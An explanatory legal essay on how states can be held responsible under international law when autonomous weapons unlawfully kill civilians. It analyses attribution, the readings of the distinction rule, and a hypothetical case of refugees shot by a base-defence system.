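# State responsibility for unlawful engagements by autonomous weapons

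## Autonomous weapons, two kinds of responsibility, and the 2019 Guiding Principles

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. When such a weapon kills people whom the law of war protects, two legal questions arise: whether a state is responsible for the deaths, and whether any individual is. The first falls under the law of state responsibility, a general body of rules that also covers matters such as breaches of trade treaties. The second falls under criminal law and has received most of the attention. Magdalena Pacholska, a scholar of international law, found in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that writers on these weapons had given state responsibility only "rather cursory treatment".

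Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They agree that the existing law of war applies and that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine, but they have agreed on little about how responsibility works after a weapon fires at the wrong people.

### The weapon and the engagement

International law has no binding definition of an autonomous weapon. The two most cited definitions come from the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions. Both describe a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person activates it.

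To engage a target is to attack it. As Pacholska explains, to select a target is to analyse and evaluate possible targets, which existing weapons do by pattern recognition. Their software compares heat, sound, shape or trajectory with a library of patterns that people have defined in advance, so the weapons do not choose their enemies at will, as the word "select" might suggest. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, guns that defend ships at close range, use this method against threats that are too fast and too numerous for a crew to handle.

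A person's hand in setting the pattern does not take a weapon out of the category. The working draft that government experts discussed in Geneva in March 2026, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is explicit on the point: a system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. (The initials stand for the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

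An engagement can go wrong by being unintended, unlawful, or both. An unintended engagement is an attack on a target that the weapon's user did not mean to strike. An unlawful engagement is an attack that international humanitarian law (the law of war) forbids because of its target or its effects. If a commander sends a weapon after one enemy tank and it destroys another, the engagement is unintended, but the target is still lawful. A commander who deliberately sends the same weapon into a crowded market intends the engagement, but it is unlawful. The hard cases for responsibility are engagements that are both unintended and unlawful.

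Whether an attack is lawful depends mainly on three rules of humanitarian law. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking what the target is.

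### Responsibility of the state and of the person

A state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts. An act or failure to act is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this test in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. A state acts through soldiers, ministers and officials, so the law needs rules of attribution to decide whose conduct counts as the state's. Lawyers disagree about whether the firing of an autonomous weapon fits those rules.

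The test does not generally require guilt. A person's intent or belief matters only if the obligation in question makes it relevant, and lawyers also disagree about whether it does when a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

Criminal responsibility is narrower because a crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the clearest cases. In these, a person uses an autonomous weapon intending to attack protected people or objects, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. It is less settled whether a person commits a war crime by being reckless, which means knowingly running the risk that the weapon will hit civilians.

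Bo and colleagues draw these categories as nested boxes. The largest holds every internationally wrongful act, the next holds violations of humanitarian law, and the smallest holds war crimes, which are the serious violations. Every war crime therefore violates humanitarian law, but many violations are not war crimes. For example, failing to take a feasible precaution breaches humanitarian law, but states have not made the breach a crime as such. A commander who skips a check he could have made may therefore make his state responsible for a violation without committing any offence for which an international court could try him.

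So an acquittal, or a decision that there is nobody to prosecute, does not settle whether the state is responsible. Pacholska treats the two kinds of responsibility as complementary and concurrent, and analyzes only what she calls, borrowing a phrase, plain "vanilla" violations of humanitarian law. Much of the writing on autonomous weapons treats "no one is guilty" as if it meant "no one is responsible".

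### The villagers case

Pacholska built a hypothetical case to test how the law handles an attack of this kind. She had to invent the case because any work on close-in defence weapons that fire at people is classified, but she modelled it on projects already in the field.

State Alpha is fighting an armed group, Beta, on foreign territory. Another state has effective control of Beta, which makes the conflict international. Alpha runs a military base near the front line and guards it with a close-in defence system that can intercept people as well as projectiles. The system is programmed to identify a person as a threat if they carry a weapon, are inside a defined perimeter around the base, and show signs of hostile intent, such as keeping off the roads or ignoring warnings. The programming excludes friendly forces, which the system can recognise by allied uniforms, for instance.

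One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. Many civilians flee, carrying machetes to protect themselves against the Beta fighters chasing them. After dark the villagers cross the fields towards the base, and the system flags them as a potential target. Alpha's commander orders the perimeter defence routine, with lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

From here the case splits.

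- **Variant I.** The commander asks human sentries to look at the approaching group. The sentries confirm that it is hostile. The commander, relying on the system's suggestion, authorises fire.
- **Variant II.** The system needs no separate confirmation, and fires on the villagers by itself.

In both variants the dead are civilians who took no part in the fighting, and they were the direct object of the attack. The attack can be explained without a malfunction. The villagers carried blades, avoided the road and ignored the warnings, so they matched the description Alpha's own people had written. That description included no way to tell an assault from an escape, and the sentries in Variant I could not tell the difference either.

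In Variant I a person authorises the attack, so the system is not attacking autonomously in the sense defined above, though Pacholska counts it among today's autonomous weapons. She calls the system in Variant II "fully autonomous", a label she reserves for machine-learning weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework. She accepts that no such weapon exists, and many military experts regard the idea as fantasy. But a weapon does not have to rewrite its rules to act as the Variant II system does. It only has to fire without waiting for a person, which also makes it autonomous under the definition used here.

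### The Guiding Principles of 2019

The forum for these questions has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2017 its parties referred the subject to the Group of Governmental Experts, which any party may join and in which non-governmental organisations also take part. In 2018 the group drew up ten "possible guiding principles". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that in 2019 the group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between humans and machines, and that the parties endorsed the whole list that November.

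The eleven principles are not binding. In the opening paragraph, the group affirms them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and presents them as a guide for its continuing work. Several do not directly address responsibility, such as those on keeping weapons out of terrorists' hands and protecting peaceful uses of the technology. Principle (a) states that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, which no state in the talks had denied. Principles (b) and (d) deal directly with who is responsible.

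Principle (b) provides that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because accountability cannot pass to machines, and that states should consider the matter across the weapon's entire life cycle. In the villagers case, this prevents Alpha from assigning responsibility to the gun, but it does not establish which person is responsible. "Human" could cover the commander, the sentries, the engineer who wrote the criteria for hostile intent or the official who bought the system, and the reference to the life cycle lengthens the list without ranking anyone on it. The responsibility in question is also for *decisions on use*. In Variant II, the commander decided to operate the system and start the warnings, but he did not decide to shoot these people. The principle does not settle whether responsibility for the first decision carries responsibility for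 the shooting, which a court would need to know.

Principle (d) requires states to ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons "in accordance with applicable international law", including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". That chain provides a structure in which to look for a responsible person. But the principle relies on existing law, so any gap in that law is also a gap in the principle. Principle (d) also covers development, which may involve civilian engineers outside any military chain of command. Three years later, Bo and colleagues reported that it was still unclear what a responsible chain of command looks like for an autonomous weapon. They added that when duties are spread over many people, an investigator may struggle to find out when and where an agent of the state committed a particular breach.

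Richard Moyes made a sharper criticism within weeks of the principles' adoption, in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy. He gave (d) some credit, reading it to imply that any accountability gap would come from faulty human management and not from the technology itself. But he worried about a commander who is *accountable*, because he holds the post, but not *reasonably responsible*, because his institution has authorised a system with too much freedom of action for him to foresee what it will do. Alpha's commander in Variant II could be in this position. Moyes feared that armed forces would gradually get used to this separation, until accountability and responsibility were spread so thinly that nobody bore either. He offered no case of this having happened, but nothing in (b) or (d) would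 prevent it.

Neither principle mentions the responsibility of states. A reader could take both as being about commanders and operators alone.

The GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records "divergent views" on whether autonomy in weapons could lead to an accountability gap, meaning harm for which no person could be made to answer. Human Rights Watch had argued in a 2015 report that it would. Brazil's delegation, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, warned of a dilution of "the very concept of accountability". Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law, for example through greater precision. Greater precision would reduce the number of unlawful engagements, but it would not settle who answers for those that still occur.

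### From the 2022 statement to the 2026 Review Conference

The group turned to state responsibility in its 2022 report. In a passage quoted by Pacholska, the report says that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that involves autonomous weapons, "entails international responsibility of that state". This added no new law, since it repeats the opening article of the 2001 text almost word for word, but it did correct the emphasis of the Guiding Principles. Under this statement, Alpha is responsible for the shooting of the villagers if the shooting is a wrongful act of Alpha. The statement does not change either part of the test for a wrongful act, attribution or breach.

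In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The fifth part of the draft dated 18 December 2025 covers responsibility and accountability. Its first paragraph says that "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals" remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons. This is a real improvement on the unspecified "human responsibility" of the 2019 Guiding Principles. But the responsibility is still for "their decisions", and applicable international law is still the test.

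The rest of the part requires states to ensure individual accountability, suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. It uses the weaker "should" for measures such as understandable interfaces, instructions and training, whose stated aims include reducing the risk of "unintended engagements". The text thus treats unintended engagements separately from possible violations, and requires investigation only of the latter. An armed force that classed the villagers' deaths as an unfortunate but lawful error could argue that it had no duty to investigate them.

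Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the removal of a line in an earlier version that required the weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users. The organisation wanted the line back to preserve human control, but the line also bears on responsibility, because an investigator who cannot trace why a system fired will have trouble showing who went wrong. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed much of the part on accountability and maintained that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon.

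The December wording was provisional, and the group agreed that no part of it had reached consensus until the whole text had. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and September 2026, followed by a final report, which the group adopted by consensus. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and that the work should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

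By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations at the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

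Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, as Imogen Foulkes reported in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and he clearly shares that position, but he follows the drafting closely. Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

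The parties eventually agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but left its legal force undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

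Supporters of a treaty say it is urgent because the weapons are cheap and likely to spread. They also object to the weapons on ethical grounds. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. Some supporters add that new rules must close gaps in accountability. Opponents answer that humanitarian law already applies in full and is sufficient, and that a treaty would therefore add restrictions but no clarity.

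The two camps are closer on responsibility than their dispute over the treaty suggests. Hinds also said that the commander "remains accountable" and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for a violation, and the treaty's opponents have accepted this since 2019. Their case against new law depends on existing law being able to deal with something like Variant II. Existing law will have to do so until 2028 at the earliest, and the first question under it is whether the shooting was an act of Alpha.

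## Attributing the engagement to a state

### Weapons used by the armed forces

Attribution looks simple if Alpha's own soldiers ran the gun. Under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. An organ is any person or body that has that status under the state's internal law. An army is the standard example, so the sentries and the commander who ordered the perimeter routine are organs of Alpha.

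Under Article 7, an organ's conduct is attributed to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so long as it was acting in its official capacity. If Alpha's headquarters had forbidden the use of the system near villages and the commander had switched it on there anyway, the shooting would still be attributed to Alpha.

Purely private acts, such as a robbery by a soldier on leave, fall outside Article 7, but humanitarian law may make the state responsible for them too. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators take "all acts" to include private ones. Paola Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, quotes the jurist Frits Kalshoven's reason for this, which is that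 soldiers at war are more likely than other officials to end up in situations where it is unclear whether they acted officially or privately. The Articles on State Responsibility allow for the wider rule, since under Article 55 special rules displace the general ones. The wider rule makes little difference in the villagers case, because Alpha's commander was plainly defending the base in his official capacity.

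The conduct of the engineers who wrote the criteria for hostile intent is harder to attribute to Alpha if they worked for a company. As Bo and colleagues explain, a private developer's conduct counts as the state's only if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. But a claimant against Alpha does not need to attribute the engineers' conduct to it, because Alpha's soldiers used the weapon. The claimant also does not have to settle whether the decision to fire belonged to one commander or to a whole chain of people, a question on which Bo and colleagues found experts divided. If everyone in the chain is an organ of Alpha, a tribunal can attribute the conduct to Alpha without choosing among them.

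### Whether the machine's autonomy breaks the link

The rules of attribution were written with people in mind. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, which Pacholska quotes, a state acts only through an act or omission by a person or group. Bérénice Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that this human act or omission must have caused the breach or contributed to it. On this view, if an operator has no real influence over what a system does, the operator's conduct cannot make the breach attributable to the state, and a claimant has to rely on someone else's conduct.

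Boutin considers four kinds of system. Attribution is easiest when the system is an aid under an operator's genuine control, such as software that helps a soldier recognise an object he can also see himself. The soldier's conduct then links the breach to the state.

Air-defence systems in automatic mode identify incoming threats and fire without human approval. The operator may be able to abort an attack, but has very little time and a limited understanding of what is happening, so Boutin gives this ability little weight. She instead bases attribution on the people who decided to deploy the system and who set the limits within which it could attack.

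Decision-support software suggests targets and a person approves them. Variant I of the villagers case is close to this. The software may suggest targets too quickly and in too great a number for anyone to check, and approval then becomes a formality. Boutin would base attribution on the operator or on the superiors who adopted the system, depending on how much control the operator really had.

Boutin's remaining case is a hypothetical future machine, "perhaps sentient", that behaves beyond human control and that people have come to regard as an independent agent. The connection between its behavior and anything a person did might be "too vague and weak" to support attribution. In her view, a court could still treat the machine itself as acting under the state's instructions, direction or control. Its conduct would then be attributable to the state under Article 8, the rule for people who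 act for a state without being its organs. She is uneasy about this solution because it supports the idea that machines have moral agency or legal personality. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, and that the human conduct that matters has moved from operators to the people who choose and deploy the systems.

Gaeta thinks it is a mistake to search for a cause. On her account, attribution is a legal operation, and conduct belongs to a state because a rule assigns it to the state. Roberto Ago, the Commission's special rapporteur, on whose reports the rules are based, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", and the Commission accepted his position. Attribution depends on whether the people concerned were performing a function of the state. Soldiers who attack with an autonomous weapon are doing so, and their conduct is attributable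 to the state even if the breach resulted from something the machine did on its own.

Gaeta also uses Boutin's examples to argue against her. For air defence and decision support, Boutin accepts an earlier decision to use the system as a sufficient cause of what the system later did. Gaeta cannot see why the decision to deploy the independent machine should count for less. If causation is this broad, it excludes nothing when a state's agent has acted, and it could make a difference only when the complaint is that someone failed to act.

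Gaeta's position fits the text and history of the Articles better than Boutin's, but she overstates their disagreement. She places any weapon that leaves its operator no chance to intervene in the category for which Boutin finds attribution problematic. Boutin reserved that category for machines that do not exist and whose development she calls speculative. She groups a gun that fires by itself within limits set by people with air-defence systems in automatic mode. The gun in Variant II can be understood this way, and on that reading both scholars would attribute its fire to Alpha. Gaeta's stronger reason for resisting the causal test is practical. She calls doubts about attribution "a dangerous intellectual exercise" because a state could answer any complaint by pointing to software that nobody can explain.

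Boutin had suggested that Article 7 might cover a machine-agent that exceeded its instructions. Gaeta's more serious correction is that Article 7 applies only to conduct attributed under Articles 4 to 6, which concern organs, bodies exercising governmental authority, and organs that one state lends to another, and not to conduct attributed under Article 8. Boutin's fallback would therefore be weakest in an unintended engagement, when the machine does something nobody told it to do. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 qualifies this slightly, since conduct can still be attributed to a state when its instructions were ignored, if the state had effective control over those who ignored them. A machine that has passed beyond human control is unlikely to meet that condition.

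internationallaw.blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) still gives causation and foreseeability a central role in its analysis of cyber operations that use AI. But the post interprets the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, so causation there helps to decide whether a state broke a rule. This is compatible with Gaeta's position, since she allows that a particular obligation may require a causal link. Francine Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026) treats hostilities that a state's armed forces conduct with AI as attributable under Article 4 and finds that the difficulties lie chiefly with armed groups.

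### The case against attribution

A few writers hold that attribution could fail. Castel and Castel (2016), in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, wrote that victims might find it "difficult or even an impossible task" to attribute the acts of fully autonomous machines that are no longer under a state's "direct and effective or operational control". They rely on Article 8, which is the wrong rule for an army's own weapon. Article 4 applies instead, and attribution under it does not depend on whether anyone controlled the organ.

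Jaemin Lee considers the matter unsettled, writing that state responsibility is "dependent upon the final conclusion of this question of the nature of AI" (quoted in Rohit Gupta, *Who Let the Bots Out*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). As Gupta reports the argument, a system might outgrow human control so far that the law had to treat it as a person. Holding its owner responsible would then be problematic if the owner neither knew of its actions nor controlled them.

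The sceptics could make a better argument from the requirement of human conduct, which Boutin and Pacholska both accept. The wrong done to the villagers was the attack on them, and in Variant II no human chose to attack them. The commander switched on a defence system, which may have been sensible. The selection of these particular people was not any person's conduct, so no rule of attribution covers it. Pacholska also points out that international law has no general rule making a state answerable for its objects, only special regimes for such things as space objects and hazardous activities. On this reasoning, the unlawful attack is not attributable to Alpha, whose own conduct may have been lawful.

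This divides a single act in two. Gaeta answers that the person who uses the weapon performs the attack, even if an algorithm identifies and selects the target. A landmine also goes off without a human decision at that moment, and nobody concludes that the explosion is no one's act. The rules on prohibited attacks also bind the parties to a conflict directly, whatever weapon they use. Lee's argument depends on legal personhood for machines, which remains a conjecture. Gupta rejects it for present systems, though he concedes that attribution to a state may one day be questionable. It remains doubtful whether a careful deployment breaches any rule at all, but that is a separate question from attribution.

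### The commander's decision and the weapon as agent

Pacholska bases attribution to Alpha on its commander's conduct. Humanitarian law addresses its rules to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and a commander must authorise the release of a weapon. In Variant II, the relevant conduct is the commander's initial decision to employ the system. Article 4 attributes that decision to Alpha, and Article 7 does so even if he disobeyed orders. She does not require proof of guilt or of a causal link between the decision and the deaths.

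This route also works under Boutin's theory, since a decision to deploy is the kind of human conduct that Boutin looks for. But Pacholska thinks it can be unfair to commanders. Suppose a very complex weapon passed its legal review, was used in a situation like those in which engineers had tested it, and still malfunctioned. The state's responsibility would depend on wrongful conduct by the commander, who would then have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges.

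Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons, those able to change their own rules of operation, as agents of the state. The word "agent" does not appear in the Articles, but the commentaries often refer to "organs or agents". The International Court of Justice, in its advisory opinion on reparation for injuries to United Nations staff, defined an agent of the organisation broadly as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska would read Article 4 as covering agents as well as organs, and would count the weapon as an agent. The state would then answer for its weapon much as it answers for its soldiers. She offers this as a suggestion for new law, and no state has yet used it. The proposal is confined to state responsibility and would not give the weapon legal personality or moral standing.

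The proposal has drawbacks. The Court was defining a kind of person, and Gupta objects that Pacholska's only legal basis for extending the definition to weapons is that nothing prohibits it. Boutin's worry about treating machines as having a kind of agency also applies here, despite Pacholska's disclaimer. Pacholska leaves open how the rules for organs would apply to weapons, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a gun to exceed its authority or act in a private capacity. A call for new law could also be taken to imply that existing law does not cover these weapons, which is the defence Gaeta wants to deny to states.

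The unfairness may also be smaller than Pacholska suggests. A finding against Alpha does not penalize the commander, and any charge against him would need its own legal basis and proof of fault. Alpha could compensate the villagers' families without removing him from his post.

Gupta prefers to rely on duties of prevention. States must not knowingly let their territory be used against the rights of other states, and they must protect people from abuses by others. A state that failed to restrain a rogue weapon would be responsible for that failure, whether or not the weapon's acts were attributable to it. But these are duties of due diligence, and Gupta admits that a state could argue that it had made its best efforts or that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. Victims therefore have a stronger claim under Article 4 when a state's own army fired the weapon.

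### Weapons used by an armed group

In the reverse of the villagers case, Beta runs the gun and the state behind Beta supplied it. Because Beta's fighters are not officials of that state, a claimant would have to show under Article 8 that they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for attributing violations by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The state must have had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. General support did not prove that the United States had "directed or enforced" the violations. In 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal required only "overall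 control" of an organised armed group. Under that test, the state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance or equip it, but need not direct each operation.

To attribute a group's conduct to a state, a claimant before the International Court of Justice must prove effective control, or else that the group depended on the state so completely that it was in substance an organ. The Court rejected overall control as the test in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia, because the test stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility too far. It left open using overall control to decide whether a conflict is international. Zigane favours overall control for weapons that use AI. She argues that opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular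 violation, whereas a claimant can more easily show that the state helped with the planning. This has some force as an argument for changing the law.

Autonomy may also matter less to the stricter test than Zigane supposes. The state has to control the operation and the people who carry it out, not the algorithm's choice of target. If officers from the sponsoring state told Beta to set up the gun beside that field on that night, the software's opacity does not prevent a claimant from proving control. If the sponsor only shipped the gun and trained a crew, it lacked effective control, as it would have if it had supplied rifles. Software might help a claimant if the sponsor's officers kept updating the gun's library of targets remotely, because Article 4 would cover their acts without any proof of control over Beta.

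A state may break the law by sponsoring an armed group even if the group's acts are not attributed to it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had intervened unlawfully by arming and training the contras, but it did not attribute the contras' violations of humanitarian law to the United States.

### States that supply weapons or targeting data

Suppose, finally, that another state, Gamma, sold Alpha the gun or feeds it data about people near the base. The shooting remains Alpha's act, but Gamma may be responsible for its own assistance. Article 16 applies when one state helps another to commit a wrongful act, so it does not cover help to a group such as Beta. The helper must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helper had committed it. The second condition is easily met where both states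 are bound by the same rules on attack, but knowledge is harder to establish. Boutin gives the example of a state that supplies possible targets for another to verify, while the recipient attacks without adequate human approval. The supplier becomes responsible once it is aware of this, for instance because the mistakes recur. Gamma would probably not be responsible for its assistance in the shooting of the first group of villagers, but it might be by the third if it kept sending data.

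The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have given the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers take this to require intent, while on another view it is enough that the weapons contributed materially to the violation. If intent is required, Article 16 will almost never apply to the supplier in an unintended engagement, because hardly any state supplies a gun intending it to mistake refugees for attackers.

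Zigane's own application of the article has this problem. She argues that American aid to Israel meets the article's conditions because United Nations reports had made violations known and the aid was part of a policy of facilitating Israel's military operations. But a policy of helping an ally fight is not necessarily a policy of helping it break the law. Her case is much stronger if material contribution is enough.

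Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions may partly fill this gap. It obliges states to "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions. On a broad reading, which the ICRC supports, this includes a duty not to assist violations by others and to take reasonable steps to prevent them. The supplier's intentions do not matter, and according to Boutin it is enough that the supplier should have known. How much a state must do depends on the gravity of the breach, the means reasonably available to it and its influence over those responsible. A supplier that can rewrite a weapon's software or withhold its updates has more influence than one that has sold shells. Lawyers still dispute whether the article creates any duty regarding other states' conduct.

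The Arms Trade Treaty also prohibits its parties from transferring arms they know will be used to commit war crimes, and requires them to assess the risk of serious violations before other exports. These duties bind Gamma regardless of the outcome of the case against Alpha. Under Article 16, however, Gamma is responsible only if Alpha committed a wrongful act. If the shooting of the villagers was a mistake that humanitarian law excuses, Alpha committed no such act, and Gamma is not responsible for assisting it.

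## Establishing the breach and what the state owes

An attack can be attributable to Alpha and kill civilians without breaching humanitarian law. The law permits some civilian deaths as incidental harm from attacks on military objectives. As Bo and colleagues point out, even an excessive toll breaches the rule of proportionality only if the attacker should have expected it. That rule does not help Alpha here, because the villagers were the target. Alpha would argue that its soldiers took them for fighters, but lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake of fact prevents a breach of the rule of distinction.

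### Two readings of distinction

Under Additional Protocol I, civilians "shall not be the object of attack". On an objective reading, a state breaches this rule whenever its forces direct an attack at people who are in fact civilians. On an intent reading, civilians are the object of an attack only if the forces intend to attack civilians, so an honest and reasonable mistake prevents a breach.

Pacholska takes the definition of such a mistake from the international lawyer Marko Milanovic. The attacker must have taken all feasible precautions to verify the target and must honestly believe that it is military, so a soldier who guesses does not qualify.

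The protocol's text offers some support for both readings. Its list of grave breaches covers attacks on civilians only if the attacker acts "wilfully". Supporters of the objective reading infer that the drafters knew how to require intent and chose not to do so in the basic rule. Their opponents rely on that rule's use of the word "object", which suggests a purpose.

Pacholska finds the intent reading defensible and cites state practice she considers modest support for it. Her main authority is a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral body with the rare power to hold states responsible for violations of humanitarian law. Ethiopia had brought a claim over civilian property destroyed by Eritrean shelling. The Commission asked whether the damage resulted from unlawful acts, "such as the deliberate targeting of civilian objects or indiscriminate attacks". It accepted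 that there was considerable evidence of destruction, but found that the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct".

The wording does not support Pacholska's reading of this passage as an unequivocal holding that distinction has a subjective element. The phrases "or other" and "such as" make deliberate targeting one example of unlawful conduct among several. The passage is about shelling, which can destroy houses when the gunners are aiming at soldiers. It does not address gunners who mistook a house for a barracks. It shows that damage alone does not prove a breach, which a supporter of the objective reading can also accept. The Commission had also confined itself to serious violations, so its failure to find one does not show that Eritrea's conduct was lawful.

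Pacholska's other judicial authority is weaker. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the High Court in London stated that the principle of distinction "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians", but a rule that prohibits intentional attacks may also prohibit unintentional ones. She concedes that the sentence was arguably not necessary to the decision, since the main dispute was over what makes a violation "serious".

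Of the three states she cites, New Zealand has taken the clearest position. Under its military manual, a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place "honestly believed to be a legitimate military target" turns out to be civilian. Israel argued in 2009, after its operation in Gaza, that a commander's intent is "critical" in reviewing compliance with distinction. The United States manual requires commanders to judge in good faith on the information available to them, but this requirement does not settle whether the state is responsible when a good-faith decision is wrong.

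Gaeta takes the objective view, holding that honest and reasonable mistakes do not affect whether a state has violated the prohibition on attacking civilians. She also sees a practical problem with the intent reading, since a claimant would have to prove what somebody in the other state's army intended or neglected. She quotes the jurist James Crawford, who called such proof "always very difficult", and expects it to be even harder in an unintended engagement.

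The best argument for the intent reading may be the maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A commander who has done everything feasible to check a target cannot do more. But the objective reading only makes Alpha, rather than the villagers' families, bear the loss from his mistake. This fits the law of state responsibility, which does not generally depend on guilt. The authorities for the intent reading are too weak to rule out the objective one, and a tribunal could adopt either.

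### Why the sentries matter

In Variant I, where sentries wrongly confirmed the threat and the commander authorised fire, whether Alpha committed a breach depends on which reading is applied. Pacholska assumes that no other precaution was feasible and concludes that there was no breach. Under Gaeta's reading, there was one. Pacholska considers it irrelevant whether the false information came from software or a sentry, because the commander's duty was to verify the target. Any resulting gap in responsibility comes from humanitarian law and would also exist if the sentries had fired rifles.

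In Variant II the system fired without separate confirmation. Pacholska finds that Alpha clearly did not do everything feasible to verify the target, and so breached the rule on precautions. This omission also means that Alpha cannot rely on a reasonable mistake, so it breached the rule on distinction too, and both readings lead to a breach.

The sentries in Variant I looked and were wrong, and they might have made the same mistake in Variant II if they had looked. On Pacholska's view, Alpha is responsible only if nobody looked, which is uncomfortable because the villagers would have died either way. The view is coherent, because the rule on precautions governs the attacker's conduct, not the outcome. But it also gives armed forces a reason to add a hurried human check before firing and call it verification.

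Alpha's position in Variant I may be weaker than Pacholska's assumption suggests. Bo and colleagues report a dispute about whether the duty to take precautions begins with the attack or earlier, when the weapon is programmed. The wider view relies on the protocol's requirement of "constant care" in military operations, a broader term than attacks. If that view is right, a tribunal could ask why nobody at Alpha had written criteria that allowed for people fleeing a battle. It could also ask what the commander knew, since a commander who had heard about Beta's attack on the village had reason to expect refugees.

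The protocol also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to presume that they are. States disagree about how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops. Alpha would cite the machetes and the ignored warnings.

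### The judgment on flight MH17

No court appears to have ruled yet on an engagement by an autonomous weapon. The closest recent decision on a misidentified target is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), which dealt in part with the downing of a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. A human crew fired the missile from a Buk launcher. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the judges found unanimously that the crew had fired at the aircraft intentionally, "most likely in the mistaken belief that it had been a military aircraft". They did not decide whether the crew belonged to Russia's own forces or to the armed separatists, because Russia was responsible for both.

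The mistake did not excuse Russia. The court accepted Dutch evidence that the launcher, operating alone, could not distinguish military from civil aircraft. Deploying it alone would therefore breach humanitarian law unless other measures allowed the crew to identify targets accurately. Russia had taken no such measures, and the court found it had breached the principles of distinction and precautions.

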